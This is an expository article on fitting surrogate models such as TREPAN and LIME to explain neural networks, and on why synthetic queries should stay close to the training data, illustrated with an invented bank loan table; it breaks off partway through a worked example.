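# Keeping synthetic queries near the training data when explaining a neural network

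## Asking a network for labels and fitting a simpler model

A surrogate is a simple model, typically a small decision tree or a linear formula, that imitates the outputs of a more complicated one. Analysts build surrogates for neural networks because a trained network stores what it has learned in thousands or billions of numerical weights, from which nobody can read a decision rule. A person can read a tree with a dozen yes-or-no tests in a minute, and if the tree gives the same answers as the network, it can serve as an explanation. The idea goes back at least to the 1990s and is still current. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes the network as a "teacher" that the simpler model learns to mimic.

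Analysts fit a surrogate to inputs and the network's outputs for them. They often have too few recorded inputs, so they generate more. But a generated input can be unlike anything the network will receive in use, and a surrogate fitted to the network's outputs for such inputs may describe behaviour of no practical interest. One remedy is to keep the generated inputs close to the training data.

Suppose that a bank has trained a network to approve or refuse loans on two features, age and years in work, and that its records hold eight applicants. (The bank and its customers are invented.)

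| Applicant | Age | Years in work | Scaled age | Scaled years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B | 26 | 6 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| C | 30 | 8 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| D | 36 | 14 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| E | 42 | 20 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| F | 48 | 26 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| G | 54 | 34 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| H | 60 | 12 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The scaled columns are (age − 20)/40 and years/40, which put both features on a range from 0 to 1.

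To explain the network, an analyst first generates inputs. The procedure or probability distribution that produces them is the generator, and each invented applicant is a synthetic sample. The network then labels these inputs. A query is any input the analyst gives the network in order to record its output. The eight recorded applicants can also serve as queries, with the network's labels replacing any in the bank's files. Finally, the analyst fits the surrogate to the pairs of inputs and labels. Dancey, Bandar and McLean (2007) follow this order in *Logistic Model Tree Extraction From Artificial Neural Networks*. They relabel the original data using the network, add generated inputs with their labels, and grow a tree on the combined data.

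### Why recorded data run short

Each test in a decision tree splits the data that reaches it, so later tests must be chosen using fewer rows. At the bank, a test for age under 33 sends A, B and C down one branch. A second test at age 28 puts C on a branch by itself, and there is no sensible way to choose a third test from a single applicant. Larger datasets only delay this problem. With 1,000 rows and even splits, a test five levels below the root is chosen using about 31 rows.

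The network can compute an output for any combination of feature values, even one that does not appear in the data, and each output takes one more run. In learning theory, this kind of request is called a membership query. The learner picks any point in the input space and receives its label.

A learner that can invent its own query points can need far fewer labels. Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, cite the case of a straight line that divides a plane into two classes. The learner's error shrinks exponentially with the number of labels if it can invent points, but only polynomially if it must choose them from a fixed pool. Bisection illustrates why. If two points have different labels, querying their midpoint halves the stretch in which the boundary can lie, and ten such queries cut the stretch to about a thousandth of its length.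 A real network's boundary is seldom one straight line, so this rate may not hold for surrogates.

The same freedom worked badly when people supplied the labels. In 1992 Baum and Lang tried a query algorithm on images of handwritten characters, and the human labellers often found the generated images meaningless, according to *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023). *Learning Using 1-Local Membership Queries* (2015) reports that the subjects moved a mouse through a space of images and clicked where a digit seemed to be at the edge of recognisability. All three rival algorithms, which did not use queries, did better. Baum and Lang suggested that finding such a boundary was beyond human competence, though a different form of question might have suited people better. Some theorists have since studied "local" membership queries, which the learner may make only near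 its training examples.

A network returns a label even for a meaningless input, in the same format as for a real case, so the analyst gets no warning that the query made no sense.

### Whole networks and single decisions

*REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026), a paper on a tool for reasoning over decision trees, distinguishes global surrogates, which approximate the whole model, from local ones, which approximate it only near one input. A global surrogate for the bank would be a single tree for all applicants. A local surrogate might explain why the network refused applicant D, and its generator would draw synthetic applicants with ages around 36 and working lives around 14 years.

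LIME, the best-known local method, usually fits a linear model to variations on the input that needs explaining. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) compared three kinds of local surrogate on five datasets and found that the linear one's agreement with the network fell fastest as the network became more complex. Local queries can also be unrealistic. For example, subtracting six years from D's age and adding six to the time in work produces a 30-year-old with 20 years of employment.

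### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which surrogate and network agree. Accuracy is the share on which a model gives the true answer. Dancey and colleagues write both as probabilities, with ĉ for the surrogate, nn for the network, X for an input and C for its true class:

- accuracy = P(ĉ(X) = C)
- fidelity = P(ĉ(X) = nn(X))

Both depend on where X comes from. A tree might agree with the bank's network on all eight recorded applicants but on only 70% of a thousand synthetic ones, and both figures would be correct. A fidelity figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which inputs it was measured on.

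Scores on the two measures can differ widely. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear surrogate to the network's predictions. For numerical outputs like these, R² measures agreement. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a model that does no better than always predicting the average. The surrogate scored 0.92 against the network but 0.67 against the real costs, which was worse than both the network (0.87) and a linear regression fitted directly to the original data (0.78).

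A surrogate meant to explain a network should reproduce the network's mistakes. High fidelity to the network therefore does not justify treating the surrogate as a description of the world.

### TREPAN

The historical precedent for this approach is TREPAN ("Trees parroting networks"), an algorithm that Craven and Shavlik introduced in the mid-1990s in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. TREPAN treats the network as an oracle, meaning that it uses the network only as a source of labels and ignores its inner workings, so it applies equally to other kinds of opaque model.

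1. The network labels every training example, and these labels replace the true ones.
2. TREPAN starts with a tree of one node and keeps a queue of nodes to expand. It picks the node n with the highest value of reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)), where reach(n) is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at n and fidelity(n) is the agreement between tree and network on those inputs. A node that 40% of inputs reach, with 80% agreement, scores 0.08. It goes ahead of a node with 10% reach and 50% agreement, which scores 0.05.
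3. Every test on the path from the root to that node becomes a constraint. If the path runs through "age under 33", any synthetic applicant for this node must be under 33.
4. TREPAN counts the training examples at the node. If there are fewer than a set minimum, 1,000 in the published experiments, it generates synthetic samples that satisfy the constraints until it reaches the minimum, and the network labels them.
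5. From this mixture of real and synthetic inputs it chooses the test that best separates the classes. The test may take an "m-of-n" form, such as "at least two of these three conditions hold", which can pack a good deal of branching into one node.
6. Each outcome of the test leads to a new node, which inherits the constraints plus one more. If the network gives practically every input there the same class, the node becomes a leaf. TREPAN makes further queries to check. By a formula in the doctoral thesis of Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, about 52 unanimous answers are enough when both tolerances stand at 5%.
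7. Growth stops at a size limit, 15 tests in the published experiments, so that a person can still read the tree.

In step 4, the share of synthetic examples depends on the size of the dataset. One evaluation problem was diagnosing heart disease from the records of 303 patients. Ten-fold cross-validation (train on nine tenths of the data, test on the remaining tenth, rotate) left about 273 patients for building each tree. TREPAN therefore chose even the first test using about 727 synthetic patients, nearly three quarters of the sample. In an evenly split tree of 15 tests, each of the eight lowest would be chosen using about 34 real patients and 966 synthetic ones. With small datasets, then, most of the examples TREPAN uses to build its explanation come from the generator. The protein-coding problem had 20,000 examples, so a tree of the same shape would have more than 1,800 real examples at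 each of its lowest tests and would need no synthetic ones to choose them.

Craven and Shavlik tried the method on four problems: heart disease, promoters (stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins), protein-coding regions of DNA, and the party of US representatives, predicted from their votes. One of the baselines was C4.5, a standard tree-growing algorithm that learned directly from the recorded data.

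| Problem | Examples | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 303 | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters | 468 | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein coding | 20,000 | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Voting | 435 | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

All these figures come from real test cases that TREPAN had not seen. Craven explains that held-out cases keep the estimate of fidelity unbiased, and that real cases weight each part of the input space by how often it occurs. The 94.1% for heart disease therefore measures agreement on actual patients, which is what a doctor would want to know about. It does not measure agreement on the synthetic patients used in building the tree.

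The promoter row shows why fidelity needs its own column, since a tree can be nearly as accurate as the network and still often fail to predict the network's output. The tree's accuracy was only 3 points lower than the network's, yet the two disagreed on 14.3% of the test cases, or about one in seven. With two classes, one of them must be right whenever they disagree. The figures imply that the cases where they disagreed and the network was right made up about 8.7% of the test set, and those where the tree was right about 5.7%.

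In his thesis, Craven reran all four problems with at least 10,000 instances per test and up to 31 tests per tree. Fidelity rose on every problem, reaching 96.0% for heart disease and 89.1% for promoters. Because the trees were larger and the search for tests had also changed, the gain can't be attributed to the extra queries alone.

*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) gives better evidence that queries help deep in a tree. Its algorithm also draws new inputs that satisfy the constraints on each path, but from a mixture of bell curves fitted to the training data. The paper compares it with an older method, "born-again" trees, using the same mixture for both. The older method draws from the whole distribution and discards points that fall outside the current branch, so it gets few new points deep in the tree. Each method extracted ten trees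 from a model of diabetes risk, with 2,000 samples. Between pairs of trees from the new algorithm, 52% of corresponding nodes had identical tests, compared with 22% for born-again trees. The new trees also matched the model more closely on held-out patients. The advantage over CART, a standard tree-growing algorithm, was often modest. On three classification problems with neural networks, agreement with the network improved by 0.007 to 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1.

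### Where the synthetic applicants come from

The simplest generator is uniform sampling, which makes every combination of values within the permitted ranges equally likely. Craven considered it reasonable for an analyst who wants the same fidelity everywhere in the input space. He doubted that a small tree could usually achieve that, so he designed TREPAN to concentrate on regions where real cases are likely to occur. One way to do this is to query the network with real but unlabelled inputs, which are abundant in some fields (uncharacterised DNA sequences, for example). Otherwise the generator needs a model of the data.

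By default, TREPAN models each feature separately by estimating its marginal distribution, which is how often each value occurs regardless of the other features. It counts frequencies for categorical features and uses kernel density estimation for numeric ones. This method places a small bell curve over each recorded value and adds the curves up, so that values between the recorded ones can also occur. The width of the curves is 1/√m for m training examples. With eight applicants, the width is 0.35 on the scaled axis, or about 14 years of age.

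To invent an applicant, TREPAN draws an age and a number of years in work separately, each from its own distribution. It might draw an age of 24, which is between A's and B's, and 36 years in work, which is close to G's 34. Each value is ordinary by itself, but together they describe someone who started work twelve years before being born. The network still approves or refuses this applicant, and TREPAN adds the decision to the data for the surrogate.

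Such draws are common. Even without smoothing, the eight ages and eight working lives form 64 equally likely pairs, only eight of which are in the table. In 18 of the 64, or 28%, the applicant would have started work before 16. Sampling uniformly over ages 20 to 60 and working lives of 0 to 40 years raises this to about 40%. Independent sampling keeps each feature realistic but discards the relationship between them, which is most of the information in this table.

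Craven partly addressed this weakness by letting TREPAN re-estimate the distributions at each node from the training examples that reach it, which restores some of the connection between features as the tree grows. Below the test "age under 33", the recorded working lives are 2, 6 and 8 years. With hundreds of such applicants, a local model would rarely produce 36, but with only three, the bell curves widen to about 23 years and 36 remains quite possible. Estimates from a handful of examples are unreliable, so TREPAN switches to the local model only if a statistical test finds that it differs significantly from the model higher up. Three applicants are too few to pass that test, so TREPAN can still generate the 24-year-old with 36 years in work. In Craven's experiments, the local models hardly changed fidelity on any problem. A later algorithm, ANN-DT, instead checks each synthetic sample's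 distance from the training data before using it.

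## What counts as far from the data

A distance check like ANN-DT's needs a definition of "far", and writers on explanation often use the word "manifold" for several different ideas. In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) call a method "off-manifold" if it evaluates the model anywhere outside the data distribution. (Shapley values divide a prediction among the features by changing some of them and recording how the output moves.) Their own method keeps evaluations inside a set that must be open, so it has some thickness in every direction, unlike a manifold in the geometrical sense, such as a curve in a plane. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, similarly treat drawing some features from their real distribution, given the others, as staying on the data manifold.

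A query can be far from the data by one definition and close by another, so which queries a filter removes depends on the definition used.

### Six definitions

Let q be a query, x₁ to x_N the training points, P the distribution of real inputs, and x₀ the input whose prediction the analyst wants to explain.

1. q is outside the support of P if some ball around q has probability zero. Real inputs never fall there.
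2. q is in a region of low density if p(q) < c, where p is probability per unit of volume and c is a cutoff that the analyst chooses.
3. q is off the manifold if its distance from M exceeds a small tolerance. M is a surface that has fewer dimensions than the input space and that real inputs are assumed to lie close to.
4. q is outside the convex hull of the training data if it is not a weighted average of training points. Formally, no weights w₁ to w_N, all at least 0 and adding up to 1, give w₁x₁ + … + w_Nx_N = q. In two dimensions the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.
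5. q is impossible in the world if no real case could have its combination of feature values.
6. q is far from the explained input if D(q, x₀) > r, for a chosen distance D and radius r.

Support, density and the manifold all depend on P, which analysts can only estimate, and an estimate can leave a definition that excludes nothing. TREPAN's bell curves are above zero everywhere, so under its model of the data even the 24-year-old with 36 years in work is inside the support. Analysts can still use density to rank such an applicant below the others, but the ranking depends on how each feature is recorded. If the bank recorded the logarithm of years in work, two applicants could swap places.

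The hull depends only on the recorded points, and a computer can check exactly whether a query lies inside it. Whether a query is impossible can't be determined from the data alone, because that depends on law, biology or logic. A query's distance from x₀ doesn't depend on the rest of the data.

### Four hard cases

Suppose an analyst encodes the hour of the day as two features, a cosine and a sine, so that 23:00 and 01:00 end up close together. All the data then lie on a circle of radius 1. The centre of the circle is the midpoint between 06:00 and 18:00, so it is inside the hull, but it is off the manifold and corresponds to no hour. If the two features were instead the eastward and northward speeds of a steady wind, the centre would represent a calm day, which could occur even though nobody had yet recorded one.

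Applicant H, aged 60 with 12 years in work, is real but isolated. On the scaled axes, H is 0.46 from the nearest other applicant, F, while each of the other seven is within 0.25 of its nearest neighbour. A to G lie close to a curve, and H is well away from it. H is inside the hull only because the hull was computed with H in the table.

A 30-year-old who left school at 16 and has worked for 14 years is plausible, though missing from the table. This applicant is outside the hull, because nobody in the table started work before 20. Starting age is age minus years in work, so any weighted average of the applicants in the table also has a starting age of at least 20. Yet the 30-year-old is only 0.15 from both C and D.

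The last case is a new photograph in which someone has shifted every pixel by one brightness level, too little for a viewer to notice, in a pattern that no camera would produce.

In the table, x₀ is a point on the ring for the first case, D for both applicants, and the unaltered photograph for the image.

| Is it far in this sense? | Centre of the ring | Applicant H | 30-year-old, 14 years in work | Altered photograph |
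|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the support | Yes | No | No, if such people apply | Unclear: random camera noise might produce it |
| Low density | Yes | Probably | Probably not | Probably |
| Off the manifold | Yes | Yes, if M is the curve through A to G | Slightly | Yes, by a tiny distance |
| Outside the hull | No | No, but yes if H is left out | Yes | Almost certainly, like the original |
| Impossible in the world | Depends on the features | No | No | As a photograph, practically |
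| Far from x₀ | No | Yes | No | No |

No two rows agree in every column. In the last entry for the ring, the centre is at distance 1 from x₀, but two thirds of the ring is farther away. A method that favours queries close to x₀ will therefore favour the centre, where there are no data, over most of the real data.

### LIME and closeness to the explained input

LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), generates samples both near the input being explained, x₀, and far from it. It gives each sample z the weight exp(−D(x₀, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance between x₀ and z and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off. The linear surrogate therefore has to match the network most closely near x₀, where the weights are highest. This weighting makes the explanation local, but it doesn't make the samples realistic because the formula doesn't include the training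 data.

For example, the invented 30-year-old with 20 years of work experience and the real applicant E are both 0.21 from applicant D. Any weight based on this distance is the same for both.

For tables, LIME's default procedure departs further from the data. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, set it out for numeric features:

1. LIME cuts each feature into four bins, each holding a quarter of the training values.
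2. For every sample, and for each feature separately, it picks one of the four bins at random. It then draws a value from a bell curve fitted to the training values in that bin and cut off at the bin's edges.
3. The network labels the sample.
4. The sample gets the weight exp(−m/(2ν²)), where m is the number of features whose bin differs from that of x₀, and ν is a width.
5. LIME fits a linear model to the weighted samples, using as its inputs only whether each feature shares a bin with x₀.

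Step 2 does not use x₀, so the samples come from the same distribution whichever applicant the analyst asks about. Like TREPAN's default draws, the samples also carry "no trace" of any correlation between features, as Garreau and von Luxburg put it. In the bank example, one sample in sixteen combines an age from the youngest quarter with a working life from the longest quarter, which would mean the person started work before the age of eight. In the ring example, a quarter of the samples fall inside the circle's inscribed square, where there is no data except at the corners.

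The weights do little to remove such samples. Garreau and von Luxburg give the default width as √(0.75d) for d features, while LIME's documentation gives 0.75√d. A sample that shares no bin with x₀ has m = d, so d cancels out of the formula. Its weight is 0.51 with the first width and 0.41 with the second, compared with 1 for a sample that shares every bin. Suppose the analyst wants to explain D and uses the documented width. A 32-year-old with 30 years in work, who would have started at age two, shares D's age bin and gets a weight of 0.64. That is more than the 0.41 given to an exact copy of applicant F, a recorded customer who shares neither bin.

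The LIME chapter of Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* criticises the unlikely samples and the arbitrary width, and calls the choice of neighbourhood an unsolved problem. It also gives a reason for sampling widely. If every sample were close to x₀, the network's output might be the same for all of them, leaving no variation for the surrogate to fit.

LIME has an option to centre the draws on x₀, but this only makes the samples more local. A variant documented by the R Project instead uses the original data as its samples and weights them by closeness to x₀. Its queries are all real data points, though few may be close to a given applicant.

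The same problem arises with text and images, where LIME deletes words or greys out patches. In *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework*, Rahnama and Boström (2019) used a statistical test of whether two sets of points come from the same distribution to compare LIME's samples for 717 newsgroup documents with the training documents closest to each one. With 20 or more samples, the test rejected a common distribution for all 717. It did the same for all 188 images tested, although the comparison there was with random images of the same predicted class. However, the test doesn't measure how far any single query is from real data. Every sample for a document is a subset of that document's words, so the samples would differ as a group from other documents even if each one read naturally.

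### The manifold hypothesis

According to the manifold hypothesis, real inputs with many features lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions. In *Manifold-based synthetic oversampling with manifold conformance estimation*, Bellinger, Drummond and Japkowicz (2017) give an example from their work with Health Canada's radiation bureau. A gamma-ray spectrum is a long list of numbers, but for a given isotope it varies mainly with the amount of material, the shielding, the background radiation and the distance to the detector. As these quantities change, the spectrum moves along a surface inside a much larger space, and a spectrum with arbitrary values would almost certainly lie off that surface.

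If the surface is curved, mixing real inputs can produce unrealistic ones. Bellinger and colleagues illustrate this with SMOTE, a method that creates data points on the straight line between a real point and one of its nearest neighbours. They applied it to points along a curve in a plane. When SMOTE chose among the three nearest neighbours, the new points clustered tightly around the old ones. When it chose among seven, the lines cut across the bends and many new points were well off the curve.

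The case for the hypothesis is strong for images. Neighbouring pixels usually show the same object under the same light, so thousands of numbers vary together, and an image made of randomly chosen pixels almost always looks like TV static. Tables have less of this structure. People designing tables usually drop any column that the others already determine, so the remaining columns each vary partly on their own. Categories change in jumps, so no smooth surface connects them. With thousands of applicants, the bank would probably see enough late starts and career breaks to fill most of the area below the curve through A to G. The data would then cover a broad region with a sharp edge, beyond which people would have to have started work too young.

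This is a matter of degree, since some tables contain tightly linked measurements. Bellinger and colleagues therefore propose testing each dataset for the manifold property before relying on it. They consider straight-line interpolation reasonable in many problems of low or medium dimension, which would include many tables.

### Why the convex hull is a poor test

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) shows that with many features, almost every new real input is outside the hull. The hull's appeal is that it needs no estimate of P and no cutoff. Many people also take it as the line between interpolation, which they trust, and extrapolation, which they don't.

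A known theorem concerns points spread uniformly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that a new point falls inside the convex hull of N earlier ones tends to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is below it. The theorem is exact only in the limit, but at d = 100 the formula gives about 11 trillion points. A point is outside the hull if it is more extreme than all the training data in at least one direction, and high-dimensional space has a great many directions. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) points to the same cause, that most of the volume is close to the boundary. The outer tenth of the radius contains 19% of the area of a disc, but more than 99.99% of the volume of a 100-dimensional ball.

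Real images behave the same way. Balestriero and colleagues took three standard image collections and reduced each image to 10, 20 or 30 numbers, either by random projection or by using the internal features of a network. With 10 numbers, 81% to 95% of the test images were inside the hull of the training images. With 30, 0% to 22% were. The test images came from the same collections as the training images, so being outside the hull did not make them unusual. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that a new point will almost never be in the hull if the features outnumber the observations, so the calculation is pointless in that case.

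Membership in the convex hull is a poor criterion even when the data lie on a low-dimensional manifold. Balestriero and colleagues tested data on a one-dimensional path that bends through many dimensions, and the number of points needed for new data to fall inside the hull still grew exponentially. The growth depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the data, which can be large for a bent path. For data on a ring, the hull is a polygon with the sampled points as its corners, and every other point on the ring lies outside it. A hull filter would therefore reject all the new real data and accept the centre, where there are no data.

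Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputes part of this. He further compressed the activity in a network's last hidden layer, using a second network that learns to summarise data in a few numbers, and found that most test inputs were inside the hull in the compressed space. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* reports the opposite for hidden-layer features without the extra compression, so the result seems to depend on that step. Balestriero and colleagues had also warned that compression can mislead. They took the corners of a high-dimensional cube, none of which is in the hull of the others, and found that common methods for drawing such data in two dimensions did not preserve this property. In any case, Bonnasse-Gahot also concludes that hull membership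 does not seem to be the relevant criterion.

### What nearest-neighbour distance can replace

The nearest-neighbour distance of a query is its distance to the closest training point. It is a reasonable substitute for distance from the manifold when the training data cover the manifold densely. With 100 evenly spaced training points on the ring, a new real point is at most about 0.03 from the nearest one, while the centre is at distance 1 from all of them. With only three, a real input halfway along the ring between two of them has a nearest-neighbour distance of 1, the same as the centre.

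A large distance from the training data can serve as a rough proxy for both low density and being outside the support, because training points are usually sparse where real inputs are rare. But a query identical to H has a distance of zero, even though the region around H is nearly empty. Distance also fails to detect small departures from the data. The altered photograph is almost exactly as far from the training images as the original, so a threshold that accepts one will normally accept the other.

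Nearest-neighbour distance is a poor guide to whether a query lies inside the convex hull of the training data, but this matters little. It also cannot replace distance to the explained input, x₀. Applicant A is a training point, so its nearest-neighbour distance is zero, but it is 0.46 from D and of little use in a local explanation of D. An analyst who wants queries that are both local and realistic has to set two limits, one on the distance to x₀ and one on the distance to the nearest training point.

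Distance also cannot show whether a synthetic applicant is possible. A 22-year-old with 10 years in work would have started at 12, but is 0.14 from applicant B. The 30-year-old who started at 16 is plausible, and is 0.15 from the nearest applicant. Any distance threshold that includes the 30-year-old also includes the 22-year-old, so separating them requires a rule about the minimum working age.

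## Why distant queries mislead the simpler model

An analyst has reason to limit how far queries lie from the data only if distant ones make the explanation worse. The argument that they do has four steps:

1. Training constrains the network only near its data.
2. A small surrogate cannot match the network everywhere, so it must disagree with it somewhere.
3. It disagrees least where the queries are most numerous.
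4. A large share of distant queries therefore lowers fidelity on real inputs.

Step 1 holds only in a weaker form, and step 2 fails for some networks, so the harm varies considerably from case to case.

### What the training data leave open

During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to bring its outputs closer to the recorded labels, measuring the error only at the training points. Suppose the bank refused applicants A, B and C and approved the other five. The rule "approve from age 33" reproduces all eight decisions, and so does "approve from 11 years in work". The two rules also agree on a 37-year-old with 15 years in work, who resembles people in the table. But the 24-year-old with 36 years in work would be refused under the first rule and approved under the second. Both rules fit the table equally well, so the network's output for this applicant depends on its architecture,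 starting weights and training procedure.

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* that within any limited training range, infinitely many functions agree to any chosen tolerance, but outside it they can diverge without limit. For example, x² and 4^(x−1) both equal 1 at x = 1 and 4 at x = 2, and differ by at most about 0.26 in between. At x = 10, the first is 100 and the second is 262,144.

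Good scores on held-out data from the same range may not show which function is right. Suppose that two candidates have a root-mean-square difference of ε and that each of n labels has random noise of size σ. Aguilar and colleagues prove that, for any test based on these labels, there is at least one candidate that the test identifies correctly with probability no higher than Φ(√n·ε/2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 100 labels, ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, this limit is 69%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. With 10,000 labels it is practically 100%, so more data can help. Labels from just outside the range, where the candidates begin to diverge, can also distinguish them.

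In one experiment, two identical networks learned the sine function between −π and π. One received x itself, and the other received the pair (sin x, cos x), an encoding also used to place the hours of the day on a ring. Both had an error of 0.3% inside the training range, on a scale where always answering zero gives 100%. Between π and 3π, the first network's error rose to 155.9%, while the second's was still 0.3%. The encoding placed the new inputs on the same ring as the training inputs, so they were not distant for the second network.

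### How networks behave outside the data

Even without labels to constrain them, a network's distant outputs tend to follow patterns. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built from ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero for a negative one. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions and applies one linear formula in each. Their proof goes roughly as follows:

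1. Multiply an input x by a growing number t. Because there are finitely many regions and each is convex, tx eventually enters one region and stays in it.
2. In that region, every class has a score that changes linearly with t. Unless two classes tie exactly, one score ends up ahead and its lead keeps growing.
3. The network converts scores to probabilities with the softmax function. For two classes, the higher probability is 1/(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the gap between the scores. A gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 5 gives 99.3%. As t grows, the probability approaches 100%.

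In practice, t doesn't have to be very large. Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor needed was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and between 8 and 28 for networks trained on three other image collections.

An analyst therefore can't always rely on the network's own confidence to filter queries. In the same experiments, a confidence cutoff that accepted 95% of real test images rejected all the smoothed noise for the digit network. But it accepted 82% of the noise images for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and 93% for the hundred-class version.

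Hein's proof describes behaviour that may appear only at a great distance, but Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that ReLU networks become almost linear close to the data. They trained networks on various curved functions and fitted straight lines to the outputs beyond the training range, along paths leading outwards from the origin. R² was always above 0.99. Their proof covers only very wide two-layer networks under idealised training, but they saw the same pattern in experiments with other depths and widths.

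A network that continues in a straight line beyond its training data will be wrong about most curved targets, including squares and cosines. Xu and colleagues also give two conditions under which it will be right. The target must be linear, and the training data must extend in every direction from the origin. Missing combinations of features can break the second condition, as in their example of a set of photographs in which camels appear only in deserts. The bank's table similarly contains no young applicants with long working lives.

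Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found a different pattern in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, which tested image and text networks on eight datasets with inputs that differed from the training data in style, source or quality. As the inputs became less like the training data, the outputs moved closer to a constant. This constant was often close to the best answer possible without seeing the input, which for a classifier is the frequency of each class in the training data. If the bank had approved 70% of its applicants, a network behaving this way would give distant applicants roughly a 70% chance of approval.

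Kang and colleagues trace this to the weights. After training, each layer responds mainly to a few directions in which the training data vary. Unfamiliar inputs line up poorly with those directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the network's biases, which are built-in constants, dominate the output. Adversarially altered digits and photographs of faces with speckled noise were exceptions, giving outputs farther from the constant than ordinary images did. The face network, which predicted age, gave higher ages as the noise increased, perhaps because rough texture looks like wrinkles.

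### Why these results differ

Confidence rises far from the data in Hein's theorem but falls in Kang's experiments. Much of the difference probably comes from how the inputs leave the data. Hein and colleagues increase the input values without limit, while Kang and colleagues keep pixel values in their usual range and change what the image looks like.

Hein's measurements support this reading. All four networks were less confident, on average, on noise images with ordinary pixel values than on real test images. Average confidence was 46% on noise and 99% on real images for digits, and 83% and 95% for CIFAR-10. The noise averages are still far above the 10% or so that a complete return to the class frequencies would give with ten equally common classes. When Hein and colleagues searched the neighbourhood of each noise image for the highest confidence, they reached practically 100% with every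 normally trained network.

Architecture also affects how a network behaves far from its training data. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) studied layer normalisation, which rescales the signals in a layer to a standard size. They prove that one layer normalisation step keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide network bounded at any distance from the data. Without one, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. In their small experiments on curves, plain networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, while those with layer normalisation levelled off. This can't fully explain the disagreement, because Kang and colleagues saw similar trends with and without normalisation.

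*Exactness at Inference* (2026) offers an explanation consistent with both results. No training data lie beyond the boundary to make the network form new pieces there, so its outermost piece continues indefinitely, whether sloped or flat.

Distant outputs can also be correct. According to *Into the danger zone* (2026), trained networks often generalise much further from their data than pessimistic guarantees imply, and the paper derives how far they can generalise if the target function is regular enough. Results can vary within one task. In *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026), a network trained on handwritten digits did relatively well on the printed digits 0 to 5 and 8, but poorly on 6, 7 and 9.

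Step 1 should therefore be that the training labels don't determine the network's outputs far from the training data. Those outputs may be regular and may even be right, but if they are right, it is because the network's design happened to suit the problem.

None of these results directly covers the 24-year-old with 36 years in work. Each value is within its usual range, so the theorems about ever larger inputs don't apply, and Kang's evidence comes from images and text with many more than two features. Xu's finding about missing combinations comes closest. For tables like the bank's, the best support for step 1 is still the observation that different rules can fit the same records.

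### What a small surrogate can match

Suppose the boundary between the network's approvals and refusals is the diagonal of the square formed by the two scaled features. An ordinary decision tree, used as the surrogate, tests one feature at a time, so its boundary can only be a staircase. If inputs are spread evenly over the square, an evenly stepped staircase made from L leaves disagrees with the network on 1/(2L) of them. That is 25% with two leaves (one test) and 3.1% with 16 leaves (15 tests). Getting down to 1% takes 50 leaves, which is already a lot to read.

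The fitting algorithm determines where the steps go. If it spreads 16 leaves along the whole diagonal, disagreement is 6.3% in the lower left quarter of the square, where the younger applicants are. If it puts all 16 in that quarter, disagreement there falls to 3.1%, but there are no steps for the older applicants.

The queries decide which arrangement wins. Let α be the share of distant queries, d_near the rate of disagreement on the queries near the data, and d_far the rate on the distant ones. The total rate is

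D = (1 − α)·d_near + α·d_far.

An algorithm that minimises D will give up one percentage point of agreement near the data whenever doing so gains more than (1 − α)/α points of agreement on the distant queries. At α = 0.9, any gain above a ninth of a point is enough.

Even a few distant queries can distort a linear surrogate, because least squares gives extreme points extra influence. The best-fitting line through the origin has slope Σxy/Σx², where x is the feature's value and y is the network's output. With 99 queries at x = 1, where the output is 1, and one at x = 10, where the output is back to 0, the slope is 99/199, or about 0.5. The single distant query has halved the feature's apparent effect. LIME's default method for tables avoids this particular problem by using bins instead of the values themselves.

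### An example with one split

Suppose the analyst fits a tree with a single test on age to 1,000 queries, of which 100 resemble real applicants and 900 have working lives that don't fit their ages. Among the realistic applicants, the network's output switches from refusal to approval at about age 33. Among the others, it switches at about 49 only because of how the network extrapolates. The analyst compares two trees by counting the queries on which each agrees with the network.

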